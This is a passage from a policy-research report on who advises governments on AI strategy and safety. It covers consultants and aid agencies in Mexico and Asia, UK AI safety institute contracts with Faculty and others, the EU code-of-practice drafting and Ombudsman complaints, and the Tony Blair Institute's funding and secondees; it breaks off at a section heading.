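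Two of these ideas closely resemble actions on Zapata and Gomez-Mont's list of five. The government created an AI subcommission under the president's office, much like the proposed steering group, and the telecoms industry chamber set out to document how companies used AI and what they needed. The research centre, the degree programmes and the ethics council are not on the list, so the government apparently adopted the ideas it could start quickly and left the rest for the consultation. The other two actions were to lead on AI in international forums and to continue the work across administrations.

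The OECD's *Los principios y guía de análisis de impacto* credits three Mexican public bodies with a set of AI principles and a guide to assessing the impact of government AI systems. At least some of Mexico's work on risk therefore did not depend on the consultants.

The plan for continuity failed within a year. After the 2018 election much of the government's digital work halted, and by 2021 President López Obrador's administration had still not followed up on the strategy, according to García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez. The Wilson Center, a US think tank, notes that Mexico later fell from 22nd to 68th in an index of governments' readiness for AI. Oxford Insights, one of Mexico's former advisers, publishes that index. Some of the fall may come from changes in the index's method or the countries it covers.

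The advisers carried on without the government. C Minds co-founded a coalition called IA2030Mx, which grew from about ten institutions to more than 110, and then chaired its work on a new set of recommendations. The OECD's *Mexican National AI Agenda* describes the result as an action plan for government, universities, civil society and industry. But according to a recommendation to the IFT, Mexico's telecoms regulator, such efforts were insufficient without continuous and coordinated government action. The British embassy also tried again, recommending a national strategy and a new agency for digital development and AI, according to Energía Debate's *Propone embajada británica creación de una agencia de inteligencia artificial en México*.

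Mexico had willing advisers, a foreign funder and a finished report, but these were not enough once the president lost interest. Ghana's new president wanted an AI strategy and kept most of the old one. The two cases suggest that advisers can shape a strategy's contents, but that governments decide whether to have one.

### JICA, BCG and the Gulf states

BCG and JICA say their joint playbook came out of JICA's experience in several countries. Most of the work they describe took place after a strategy already existed.

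Egypt published its strategy in 2019 and in 2024 asked JICA to help identify projects to carry it out. They cut a list of more than 100 ideas to 11 and then to four: AI for reading medical scans, forecasting for the electricity grid, a platform for testing AI systems under controlled conditions, and a central hub for talent, computing and research. BCG and JICA describe the criteria as social impact, feasibility and strategic alignment. Their accompanying chart also lists fit with JICA's existing work in Egypt and with "JICA's areas of excellence". An aid agency can reasonably choose projects it is good at, but a project addressing a risk that JICA had no experience with would have had little chance of reaching the final four, even if the strategy had mentioned that risk.

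JICA became involved in Vietnam three years after the 2021 national strategy, which aimed to train 50,000 AI practitioners. JICA advised on the curriculum, compared Vietnamese courses with Japanese ones and helped plan a talent programme. By 2025, more than 1,700 students and 500 working professionals had earned certificates. This increased capacity, but nothing in the description of the work concerns risk.

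JICA's role in India and Indonesia is less clear. It was a partner in Telangana's data exchange, a platform where companies and universities can use government datasets, but that is a state project. BCG and JICA also list the IndiaAI Mission, the national programme, among JICA's "engagements" but do not describe anything JICA did for it. They say JICA has worked in Indonesia and describe several projects there, but do not describe any role for JICA in them, so the table omits Indonesia.

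BCG's role is even harder to find. Three of the playbook's six authors work for BCG in India, and the firm is a partner of JICA's digital unit, but the country cases credit only JICA. A school programme in the Indian state of Rajasthan may be an exception. BCG and JICA call it an initiative of the state's education department, but their footnote cites a page about client work on BCG's website.

The Gulf states are also missing from the table. Awad, Felden and colleagues, writing for BCG in the Middle East, name no client, country or year for the government work behind the firm's ASPIRE framework. In their playbook, they praise the United Arab Emirates' AI strategy and Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, but BCG does not claim to have worked on either. BCG, McKinsey and other firms may well have written large parts of Gulf strategies, but outsiders cannot establish which firm did what without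 a tender, a credit line or a named client.

### What these records leave out

Seven of the eight cases in the table involve a foreign government or its aid agency, and none shows a large management consultancy writing a strategy. This probably reflects which work gets disclosed more than who does it. Aid agencies spend public money and like to publicise their projects, whereas a consultancy's contract with a ministry may be confidential. The table therefore can't show how often outside advisers write strategies or which kind of adviser writes the most.

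None of the evidence in the table comes from a contract or terms of reference, which would show what the adviser had to deliver and whether the client had excluded any subjects. Without these documents, it is impossible to tell whether The Future Society left loss of control out of Ghana's text or never had the chance to include it.

Advisers also choose which projects to discuss and how to describe them. Zapata and Gomez-Mont call Mexico "a blueprint for other governments" in an article that also reports that the government's work had halted. Advisers have little reason to publish accounts of drafts that ministers discarded, so advice is probably adopted less often than the public cases suggest.

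Acknowledgements can overstate or understate an outsider's role. In the 2023 text, Ghana's ministry thanks Google AI, Microsoft, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the Tony Blair Institute and many others for taking part in workshops and interviews, which may have meant an hour's conversation. Someone who rewrote a chapter might not be mentioned.

Databases of national strategies also contain errors. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, marks Ghana's 2023 text as enacted in October 2023, while iAfrica calls the 2026 launch Ghana's first national AI strategy. The OECD's *Republic of Ghana National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2023–2033* (2026) is an entry for the old version. Ghana's contact person added it two days before the president launched the new one.

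The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub lists a report by Oxford Insights and C Minds as Mexico's national strategy. García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez more cautiously call their material "projects" for a strategy, but they also base their Mexican entry on the consultants' report and the coalition's agenda. A researcher who used either source to find out which risks the Mexican government considered would mostly learn what its advisers thought.

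Nobody appears to have counted how many national strategies name no outside adviser. Outside help may be common in Africa. Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) found that most of the governments it reviewed depended on donors or general technology budgets to fund their AI plans. GIZ (2025) supported a playbook with policy profiles of seven African and Asian countries, including Kenya, Uganda and South Africa. But funding a plan is different from writing it, and a profile in the playbook shows only that GIZ was following that country's policy. Even a full count of acknowledgement pages would not distinguish ministries that worked alone from those that did not say who had helped them.

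## Contracts for AI safety testing and rule-writing in the UK and the EU

The UK and the EU have published more about their contractors than Ghana, Rwanda or Mexico have. British registers list many of the contracts awarded by the government's AI safety institute, usually with prices and dates. In the EU, a formal complaint drew attention to the firms that helped the European Commission organise the drafting of rules for advanced AI. Contracts are strong evidence of who did paid work and roughly what it was, but much weaker evidence that the supplier changed anyone's mind.

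### What the UK bought from Faculty

Faculty, a London AI consultancy founded in 2014, started work for the UK's AI safety team on 5 September 2023. Contracts Finder (2023), a government register, lists a price of £487,325 and an end date of 3 November, the day after the first AI Safety Summit closed. The notice links to the summit's web page. It describes the work only as "AI Safety Research Services" connected to "a unique capability Faculty have", without naming any risk.

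This was a direct award, a public contract given to one supplier without competition. Officials explained in a second register, under Find Tender's *AI Safety Research Services*, that for technical reasons only Faculty could supply the services.

Faculty received another direct award in January 2024, worth £1,054,475 over three months. Contracts Finder (2024) lists four subjects: "Multi modal models, Jailbreaking pipeline, Bio data obfuscation and Spear-phishing". Multimodal models handle images or sound as well as text. Jailbreaking means tricking a model into giving answers that its developer has tried to block, and spear-phishing means sending a fraudulent message tailored to one victim. "Bio data obfuscation" is less clear, but presumably concerns disguising dangerous biological information. The registers differ on some details. Find a Tender (2024) dates the contract to 16 January, five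 days after the work's stated start date, and lists the buyer as a ministry that the government had abolished the year before.

In October 2024 the institute ordered £298,630 of work on threat models, which describe how attackers might get past an AI system's defences. According to Contracts Finder, Faculty had to map the weak points and safeguards of "selected closed-source" systems, whose developers keep the underlying model private. The institute wanted "a significant strategic collaborator". According to a Contracts Finder notice for the same order, the supplier would also enrich the institute's "taxonomies of safeguards and attacks". The classification of attacks matters because it influences what later testers look for. The order form, Contracts Finder's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), lists two subcontractors, Blacksmiths Group and Tulpa.

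The last known order dates from 20 December 2024 and ran for three months, with an option for three more. Officials blacked out its subject and price before releasing the order form, which is also on Contracts Finder. The visible parts require weekly meetings and progress reports. The institute owns whatever Faculty develops, but Faculty may reuse it indefinitely after giving notice, unless the institute reasonably objects. Faculty could therefore use a test it built for the British government as a template in its work for another client.

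The public descriptions of Faculty's work all concern people misusing AI. They cover biological weapons, crime and spear-phishing, which is an early step in many cyberattacks. None mentions loss of control, bias or jobs.

### Was Faculty the only possible supplier?

Officials gave technical expertise as their reason for skipping competition, but some people doubted this at the time, according to Computing's *Faculty AI wins £3m education contract for ‘content store’*. One reason for doubt is that officials used the same sentence about another company. In Find Tender's *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI’s AI Safety Programmes* (2024), they wrote that only Gryphon Scientific, a US company, could supply a £267,618 contract. Both statements could be true, since the companies may have done different work, but officials seem to have used a stock phrase.

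Eighteen suppliers, 13 of them small or medium-sized, bid for a 2025 contract to test the cyber and autonomous capabilities of AI models, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). But a market in July 2025 doesn't prove there was one in September 2023, when the summit was less than two months away and very few companies had tested advanced models. Time pressure is a weaker excuse for the January 2024 award, because the summit was over by then.

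The number of bids is a better guide than the notice's label for identifying uncompetitive contracts in these registers. The notice with 18 bids is labelled "Award of a contract without prior publication of a call for competition", as are Faculty's direct awards. The institute had bought the work through a list of pre-approved AI suppliers, so it did not need to advertise publicly.

### Faculty's other customers

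Most criticism of Faculty concerns the rest of its business. The Guardian article *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech* (Jolly, 2025) described Faculty as one of the most active sellers of AI services in the UK. Faculty resells other companies' models, notably OpenAI's, and advises clients on using them, but it does not develop models of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic make.

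In the full article, carried by the Ghanaian site Rainbow Radio as *British AI startup with government ties is developing tech for military drones* (2025), Hadean, a British startup, said it was working with Faculty on identifying subjects, tracking moving objects and exploring autonomous drone swarms. The Guardian understood that this work did not include weapons targeting. Faculty cited confidentiality agreements and would not say whether it was working on drones that could apply lethal force.

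Faculty replied that it had worked on AI safety for a decade, had "rigorous ethical policies" and followed the Ministry of Defence's ethical guidelines on AI. A Faculty executive later told Sifted, a news site about European startups, that many people had "treated it as an advert". The Guardian disclosed that its owner, the Scott Trust, invests in a venture capital firm with a minority stake in Faculty, which if anything gave the newspaper a reason to be less critical of the company.

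The defence work matters less for AI safety testing than the reselling does. Autonomous weapons are not on the risk list, and a company can build drone software and still test chatbots honestly. But a company that resells OpenAI's models may lose business if a test finds them unsafe. The Stack (2026) lists OpenAI among Faculty's customers, and Faculty tested OpenAI's o1 model before release.

The government defended Faculty's work for the institute by saying that "crucially, they are not conflicted through the development of their own model". That rules out a conflict from developing a model, but not one from reselling. The October 2024 order made the problem more concrete because it asked for the weak points of closed-source systems, and OpenAI's main models are closed-source. Neither the notice nor the order form names the systems. The order form adds no special terms, so any protection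 against conflicts depends on the government's standard conditions and on what officials asked Faculty in private.

But a company that had never worked with OpenAI's models would probably be worse at finding their weaknesses. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, told the Guardian that companies with such broad portfolios "have questions to answer" about how they keep their advice independent and avoid exploiting what they learn, but he did not call for Faculty's exclusion. Natalie Bennett, a Green member of the House of Lords, compared Faculty to someone who is a poacher and a gamekeeper "at the same time".

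The institute was a fairly small customer for Faculty. Its three orders with public prices total about £1.84 million over 19 months, while Faculty's sales were £32 million in a single year. The Guardian counted at least £26.6 million in Faculty contracts across the UK government, and Computing put the figure at about £45 million over three years. Computing also noted that Faculty had lent a member of staff to the technology secretary's office. More recently, Faculty won a contract worth up to £6 million to build central AI infrastructure for a government department, according to Contracts Finder (2025), and another, also listed on Contracts Finder, worth £1.5 million for trial AI services. Because Faculty earns this much from helping government adopt AI, it has some reason not to alarm its customers.

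Even so, this kind of conflict would be more likely to soften a test result than to remove a risk from the government's list, because the institute wrote the orders and chose the subjects.

### The institute's other suppliers

Faculty attracted most of the press coverage but only a small share of the money. The table lists ten other suppliers, drawn from the two government registers and, for RAND Europe, from Stotles' *CNI Monitoring*, an entry in a commercial tender database. One of the second-largest contracts is for "Research Unit Strategy Services", which Find Tender's *AISI RU Strategy Services* (2025) does not describe further.

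| Supplier | Value | Work | How chosen | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | Up to £5m | Tests of cyber and autonomous capabilities | 18 bids | Find a Tender |
| Prolific | £5m | Participants for studies of how AI helps and affects people | 2 bids | Find a Tender |
| Amber Labs | £4.9m | "Research Unit Strategy Services" | 4 bids | Find a Tender |
| Frontier Economics | £3m | Research and analysis on request until 2027 | Two-stage competition | Contracts Finder |
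| Smarter Society | £2.3m | Running a fund for outside tests of dangerous capabilities | Pre-approved list | Contracts Finder |
| Capgemini | £1.875m | Building up the market for safety tests | Pre-approved list | Contracts Finder |
| Mila | £720,000 | *International AI Safety Report*, 2025/2026 | Direct award | Find a Tender |
| RAND Europe | £348,959 | Ways to monitor AI risks in critical infrastructure | Unclear | Stotles |
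| Pattern Labs | £293,151 | Cyber tests and analysis of safeguards | Direct award | Contracts Finder |
| Gryphon Scientific | £267,618 | "Analysis and Research" | Direct award | Find a Tender |

Each of the first five contracts is worth more than Faculty's three priced orders combined, although including the December order, whose price is hidden, could change that for the smaller contracts. The five contracts also cover areas that Faculty's work does not, including loss of control. The institute has paid Rethink Priorities, a non-profit research group, to test autonomous capabilities, which are the abilities an AI system would need to operate outside human control.

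In these notices, the institute's own researchers appear to have set the questions before the institute looked for outside help. Faculty contributed to threat models that the institute's Safeguards team was writing. The Research Unit already had a set of tests and wanted the Smarter Society fund to "massively increase" their number. The institute also gives grants to outside experts through a Challenge Fund to fill gaps in "AISI's priority research areas", according to Contracts Finder.

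Two of the larger contracts are harder to classify. Frontier Economics, a consultancy, won a two-year contract because the institute wanted a supplier who had "built up the domain knowledge about AISI's work". This saves time on every new project, but it can also make a client dependent on one firm. Amber Labs's contract, for "Strategy Services", has the title that comes closest to setting priorities, but it is among the least informative. The title could mean advice on which risks to study, or project management and recruitment plans.

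Non-commercial partners also need scrutiny. According to Find a Tender, Mila, a research institute in Montreal, received its direct award partly because Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, had tailored the organisation to complement his own research. That is a sensible reason to choose Mila, but it also means the UK government pays for part of the work on the *International AI Safety Report*, the source of most of the risk list. A research institute has no AI deployment to sell, but its staff may have strong views about which risks deserve attention.

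Notices can also appear late. Smarter Society started work in October 2024, but the notice for its contract appeared almost a year later, more than six months after the contract ended.

### How the EU drafted its code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. In September 2024 the European Commission appointed thirteen experts to write the code. About 1,000 participants could comment through plenary sessions and workshops, according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

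The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on these models, also gave a support contract to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels, as Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. Technopolis Group, another consultancy, says in *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) that it also helped prepare the EU's AI code, but doesn't explain how.

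According to the summary of MLex's *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models*, external consultants would manage the drafting process. The thirteen experts wrote the code itself, although the headline suggests that consultants took it over. Managing a process with 1,000 participants still gives a contractor some influence, because somebody has to arrange the agenda, decide who speaks and condense the comments. If the experts read only a summary of the feedback, whoever wrote it could leave out a subject without anyone noticing. It is not public whether Wavestone, Intellera or CEPS summarised the feedback.

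Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that monitor corporate lobbying, found that AI developers, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, attended dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. Civil society groups, publishers and small companies mostly had to vote for questions and comments with emojis in an online tool. The campaigners concluded that large technology companies had "weakened the rules around advanced AI". Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels.

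A meeting for the companies that must follow the rules is not improper in itself, because they know things about their models that nobody else does. But the campaigners' first complaint was about companies lobbying for themselves, so it would apply even if the Commission had hired no consultants.

### The complaint about Wavestone and Intellera

In June 2025, the two groups filed a complaint about the consultants with the European Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of EU institutions. They argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules.

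Wavestone announced in 2023 that it would work with Microsoft to introduce Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in French companies. It received a "Microsoft Partner of the Year" award in 2024, the year the drafting began. Microsoft was also one of the developers at the dedicated workshops. Intellera belongs to Accenture, a large consultancy that earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. The campaigners directed their commercial objection at these two firms, and it applies less obviously to CEPS.

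Kroet reported that the Commission's tender ruled out bidders with conflicting interests that "may negatively affect" their work. The campaigners read this strictly and argued that the Commission should reject any consultancy with a vested commercial interest, but the rule excludes a firm only if the interest might harm its work. A partnership with Microsoft would matter far more if Wavestone were summarising comments on Microsoft's duties than if it were booking rooms. Outsiders cannot apply the Commission's test without a public description of each firm's tasks.

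The Commission's denial of favouritism came before the complaint and did not address the consultants. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that the campaigners said the Commission had not responded to them. No outcome of the complaint is public. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three AI inquiries under way in 2026, none of which concerns the code's consultants.

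That silence is hard to interpret, because the Ombudsman has acted on another of Corporate Europe Observatory's complaints. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* (2025) describes the resulting inquiry into how the Commission develops technical standards for AI. The Ombudsman has also opened an inquiry into the Commission's appointment of Jim Hagemann Snabe as AI envoy. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, he owns millions of euros of stock in AI companies. In *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*, Transparency International EU called on the Commission to withdraw the appointment. The complaint about the consultants may have failed on a formality, or the campaigners may have settled the matter another way.

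### Two earlier conflict cases

The Ombudsman had dealt with similar contracts before. In 2020 the Commission hired a division of BlackRock, the investment company, to study how banking rules should treat environmental and social risks. According to Keating's *EU watchdog slams Commission for appointing BlackRock as ESG finance advisor*, the Ombudsman ruled that the Commission had not adequately considered conflicts of interest. The Ombudsman also suggested clearer guidance for staff who award policy contracts.

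In the second case, the Commission hired a consultancy in February 2022 to study EU merger decisions. The consultancy had previously helped multinational companies prepare their own merger requests. A campaign group complained, as did a member of the European Parliament (case 1292/2023/KR). The Commission at first defended the award and said it had taken measures to limit the risk. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission dealt with concerns* (2023), the Commission ended the contract two months after the Ombudsman opened an inquiry, because people might perceive the study as biased.

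The Commission rewrote its procurement guidance in August 2022, after the merger award but before the code's consultants were hired. The guidance defines a "professional conflicting interest", sets out when staff must reject a bidder, lets them ask bidders for more information, and requires them to judge whether a bidder's safeguards are adequate. The Ombudsman welcomed the guidance but warned that it would work only if staff applied it critically.

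The officials who chose Wavestone and Intellera therefore had better rules than those who chose BlackRock. They may have asked the right questions and received satisfactory answers, or accepted a signed declaration instead. The award file would show which. In the merger case, the Ombudsman asked to see the equivalent file but dropped the request once the Commission had ended the contract.

The two precedents show that the Commission will sometimes drop an adviser because of how the arrangement looks, but neither shows that a conflicted adviser changed a policy. The BlackRock ruling was about how the Commission had checked for conflicts, and the merger contract ended before the Ombudsman made any finding about it.

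### One owner for Faculty and Intellera

Accenture now owns both Faculty and Intellera. It had completed its purchase of Intellera, which had 1,400 staff, by 22 May 2024 (CIMdata, *Accenture Completes Acquisition of Intellera Consulting*, 2024). Consulting Magazine's *Accenture Completes Acquisition of Intellera Consulting* (2024) describes Intellera as one of Italy's main advisers to the public sector. Accenture completed its purchase of Faculty on 16 March 2026 (Accenture, 2026) and made Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, its chief technology officer.

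Intellera was already part of Accenture when the experts began drafting the EU code, so the campaigners were right to treat Accenture's business interests as Intellera's own. Faculty was still independent when the UK institute placed its four known orders with the company, so Accenture's ownership cannot have influenced that work.

If the institute hires Faculty again, it will be hiring part of Accenture, a group of about 784,000 people whose stated strategy includes leading the "widespread adoption of AI". Accenture also owns the company that holds the right to reuse what Faculty developed under the December 2024 order, unless the institute objects. Nothing suggests that Faculty and Intellera have shared information about their government clients. But governments that want a second opinion on AI safety will need to check who owns the second adviser, because two advisers with different names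 may now have the same parent company.

### Who helps the EU's AI Office test models

The AI Office later split a €9.08 million tender for technical help into six lots. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, five of them cover specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks. The first three closely match the severe risks on the risk list. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* lists their budgets as €1.8 million, €2 million and €1.8 million, which add up to about 62% of the total.

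The group of safety organisations that won the weapons lot includes FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation; SecureBio, which assesses biological threats; and SaferAI, which works on AI governance. FAR.AI says in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that it will spend three years building risk scenarios, testing models and briefing the Commission. It will also help with tests on the manipulation lot.

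Technopolis Group, a consultancy, won the lot on sociotechnical risks. Its partners include TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis helped with the code and now helps to enforce the law behind it. The winners of the lots on cyberattacks and loss of control are less clear.

These contracts may give outsiders more influence than the code did. FAR.AI and its partners will help produce the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as dangerous. If a threshold is too high, no model might ever reach it, even though the risk remains on the list. A specialist non-profit has less commercial reason than a firm that sells AI to set thresholds too high, but it may tend to set them too low, because alarming results bring attention and funding to its field.

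The AI Office has people who can check this work. It employs more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The European Commission also plans to fund an EU capacity to evaluate models, partly to build European expertise. For comparison, the weapons lot alone brings in six organisations, including subcontractors. Few national governments could assemble that much specialist knowledge without outside help.

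### Can anyone trace an omission to a contractor?

The EU code does not fit well with the theory that commercial advisers steer governments away from severe risks. The Commission published the final version in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories that develop the most advanced models to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. These include all three severe risks, and no evidence suggests that Wavestone or Intellera tried to remove any of them.

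The code may still have a gap on energy use. The AI Act requires developers to keep information about the energy their models use, but a member of the European Parliament complained that the code seems to exempt them in some circumstances. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. If the complaint is correct, the exemption would count as an omission, because energy use falls under environmental harm on the risk list. But the complaint concerns the Commission's handling of the code, and nothing published about it links the exemption to a contractor. The developers had an interest in a lighter duty and held their own meetings with the chairs.

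According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission told the complainant that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate, not amend it. If so, anything the drafters leave out is likely to stay out, and the people who sort the comments during drafting matter more than they would if officials could revise the text afterwards.

The campaigners' claim that the rules became weaker could also be true even if the list of risks is full, because a code can include loss of control while requiring companies to do very little about it. Comparing the successive drafts would show when a duty became weaker, but not who had asked for the change. To find that out, a researcher would need the participants' original comments and any summaries the thirteen experts received. If a contractor wrote the summaries and they repeatedly left out comments on one risk, that would be evidence of narrowing.

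In the UK, Faculty's first contract began about two months before the institute opened, so Faculty's staff could have contributed to early decisions about what to test. But the contracts contain no evidence that Faculty chose the institute's early focus on severe risks, which Meyer described.

The contracts show that advisers had access to officials. Faculty met officials every week under the December order, and the institute expected Faculty's October work to contribute "key information" to its security models. Advisers are most likely to influence priorities when they are hired to advise on them, but the public documents give the least detail about that work. The December order's subject is blacked out, and the documents describe £4.9 million of work by Amber Labs in four words.

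## Investigations of think tanks and seconded staff

Contract registers omit most of what think tanks and seconded staff do, because a think tank can advise a minister for free and a secondee's employer may pay the whole salary. Most of the evidence about them comes from journalists, who have relied on interviews, leaked papers and freedom of information requests. In the UK, critics accuse the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) of promoting AI adoption and playing down the risks. In the US, critics accused a group of donors and think tanks of filling Washington with people who worried too much about severe risks and too little about harms that AI was already causing.

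### The Tony Blair Institute's money and access

TBI is a non-profit led by Tony Blair, the former British prime minister. It publishes policy papers and advises governments directly, so it is part think tank and part consultancy. It relies heavily on money from Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, a US company that sells databases and cloud computing to governments.

Reporters from the investigative newsrooms Democracy for Sale and Lighthouse Reports spoke to 29 current and former TBI staff, most of whom did not want to be named. Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin report in *Larry Ellison's £257m bet on Tony Blair* that Ellison's foundation has given or pledged at least £257 million since 2021. A longer version of the investigation, Agência Pública's *Inside Tony Blair's Toxic Tech Lobbying Machine*, divides the money into $130 million for 2021 to 2023 and $218 million in later pledges. TBI had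 more than 900 staff, worked in at least 45 countries and had a turnover of $145.3 million in 2023. By comparison, Policy Exchange and the Institute for Public Policy Research, two well-known British think tanks, had incomes of about £4.3 million each.

Government documents show that TBI had easy access to ministers after Labour won the 2024 election. In a private meeting, Blair told Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, that there was "no other route to growth" than AI. Blair also encouraged Kyle to meet the Ellison Institute of Technology, a for-profit research institute in Oxford that Ellison funds. In May 2025 Kyle emailed officials to tell them to work with TBI on a planned national data library, and attached "the initial scoping work from TBI".

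The best-documented case concerns health data. In May 2024 TBI proposed a "single front door" to National Health Service (NHS) data and a host for the data outside the NHS, with the government still in control. Less than two months after the election, the health department's head of digital policy met TBI's health policy director, Charlotte Refsum, and asked for help with a public consultation. Refsum then joined a government working group on data and technology, and the government's ten-year plan for the NHS included both of TBI's ideas.

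This sequence makes it likely that TBI had some influence, but the health department may already have wanted the same things. In the officials' favour, the documents also show that they had briefed their head of digital policy to tell Refsum in that meeting that the department needed to "learn lessons" from earlier scandals over sharing health data with private firms.

Some of the investigation's evidence is weaker than it looks. In February 2025 Ellison told a conference in Dubai that NHS data was too "fragmented", and two weeks later TBI published a report that called the UK's data infrastructure "fragmented and unfit for purpose". Two weeks is a short time to research and write a report, so Ellison and TBI probably shared this view before the conference.

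### What TBI's staff alleged

Two employees recalled that sections about risks began to disappear from their draft reports. Agência Pública adds that "higher-ups" removed them. These accounts are the closest the investigations come to direct evidence of narrowing, although the removals happened inside the adviser, not a government. Neither account specifies which risks the sections covered or which country the reports were for.

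Marvin Akuagwuagwu, a data analyst in TBI's Africa unit in 2022 and 2023, made a similar complaint under his own name. He said senior colleagues dismissed his warnings about unreliable power supplies and cybersecurity when TBI introduced new technology to African countries. He worked on Covid vaccine delivery, so his account concerns TBI's general attitude to technology rather than an AI strategy.

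Most of the other allegations concern commercial interests. Former staff described their work as "tech sales" and recalled joint retreats with Oracle. One said Kenyan officials had heard so many pitches for Oracle that they joked about "Uncle Larry". Another feared that poor countries would accept free cloud services and then be unable to stop using them when Oracle began to charge.

TBI replied that it and Oracle were "two separate entities" that worked together to support some of the world's poorest countries. It said it did not advocate for Oracle or any other technology provider and took no part in its clients' procurement. Its chief policy strategist, Benedict Macon-Cooney, had earlier said there was "no conflict of interest, and donations are ringfenced". TBI did not address the missing risk sections in its published replies.

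TBI's financial papers support part of what the staff said. They show that the share of its client countries receiving technology-related help rose from one in five in 2020 to more than four in five in 2022. The increase coincided with Ellison's first donations, but also with the pandemic, when TBI was helping governments deliver vaccines.

Two other documents fit the staff's account less well. One is a draft AI policy for Ethiopia, seen by the journalists, in which TBI called for self-driving cars while the country was on the brink of civil war. One of the draft's authors questioned the proposal in a comment on the text. TBI was working on the draft in 2020, before the donations that the journalists counted, so those donations cannot fully explain its enthusiasm for technology. The other document is a tender that Rwanda, where TBI had worked for more than 15 years, issued in 2021 to replace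 Oracle's systems because they cost too much. Having TBI as an adviser evidently did not stop Rwanda from looking for another supplier.

Insiders cited in *Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir* (Geoghegan, Bulman and Ramalho da Silva) say TBI is developing AI tools to help political leaders make decisions and plans to sell them to governments. They also say Ellison was going to fund the work but changed his mind. TBI lost $4.3 million in 2024 and later cut dozens of jobs. It declined to comment. If the insiders are right, TBI has a more direct reason than loyalty to a donor to play down the risks of AI, because a more cautious government might not buy its tools.

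### Secondees in the UK's technology department

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) led the UK's AI policy until the government broke it up in 2026. The Tony Blair Institute, the Ellison Institute and Faculty had all placed staff in DSIT, according to *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* (Shone, 2026), an article on the British news site openDemocracy.

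The main case was that of Laura Gilbert, who until January 2025 ran the government's AI incubator, a team that builds AI tools for the civil service. Shone reported that TBI hired Gilbert and then seconded her straight back to her old job. This could be a loophole in the rules that stop former officials from lobbying their old colleagues. TBI said she was helping to oversee her team's move into the department. Gilbert told openDemocracy that the secondment came from the Ellison Institute, not TBI, and was a short handover to an interim replacement.

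Most of the evidence supports Gilbert's account of who employed her. The Ellison Institute of Technology's *Dr Laura Gilbert* lists her as the institute's head of AI for government. OpenUK's *Dr Laura Gilbert* says that in this role she was seconded to TBI for one day a week and to DSIT for another. Geoghegan and colleagues also say that she joined TBI after four months at the Ellison Institute. But both biographies call her an expert adviser on AI to DSIT, which sounds broader than handing over a team. Which institute employed her also matters less because Ellison funds both.

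The rules on lobbying allow former officials a lot of contact with government. When a move from DSIT to TBI came up for approval (possibly the same move described above), the UK government told the official not to use government contacts to influence policy for TBI's benefit. But it allowed contact about TBI's work "on matters aligned with government policy". Because TBI and the government agreed on so much, that exception could cover most of what a former official would want to discuss.

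Tom Westgarth, a senior policy adviser at TBI, spent 11 months at DSIT from November 2024 while TBI paid his salary. He worked on the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's main plan for AI. Shone says Westgarth's LinkedIn page claimed a key role in drafting the plan, but the passages openDemocracy quotes from it describe "delivering" the plan and giving "strategic steer" on its priorities. The difference matters because someone who drafts a plan has more power to leave out a risk than someone who joins later to deliver it. TBI replied that Westgarth had announced the secondment at the time.

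Faculty placed staff in Kyle's office before the election and in his department, DSIT, afterwards. During the 2024 campaign, one employee worked in his office one day a week for two months, which Labour declared as a donation worth £36,000. In October 2024 Faculty sent a mid-level employee, possibly the same person, to DSIT for four months. Faculty was also working for the AI safety institute during that period, but nothing suggests that the secondee was involved in its contracts. The government declined to say what the secondee did, and Faculty did not respond to openDemocracy.

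Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, said the UK would not get an independent digital strategy by asking the Tony Blair Institute and the Ellison Institute to help write its policy. A government spokesperson replied that the government made "no apologies for bringing cutting-edge expertise" into government and that the usual ethics rules applied to every secondee.

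The secondments are well documented, but there is little public evidence of their effects. Nobody has published a page that Gilbert, Westgarth or the Faculty employee wrote or changed. Their publicly known tasks concern AI adoption and the government's own AI tools, so they provide very little evidence of how the UK chose which severe risks to study.

### TBI's laboratory and the institute the UK built

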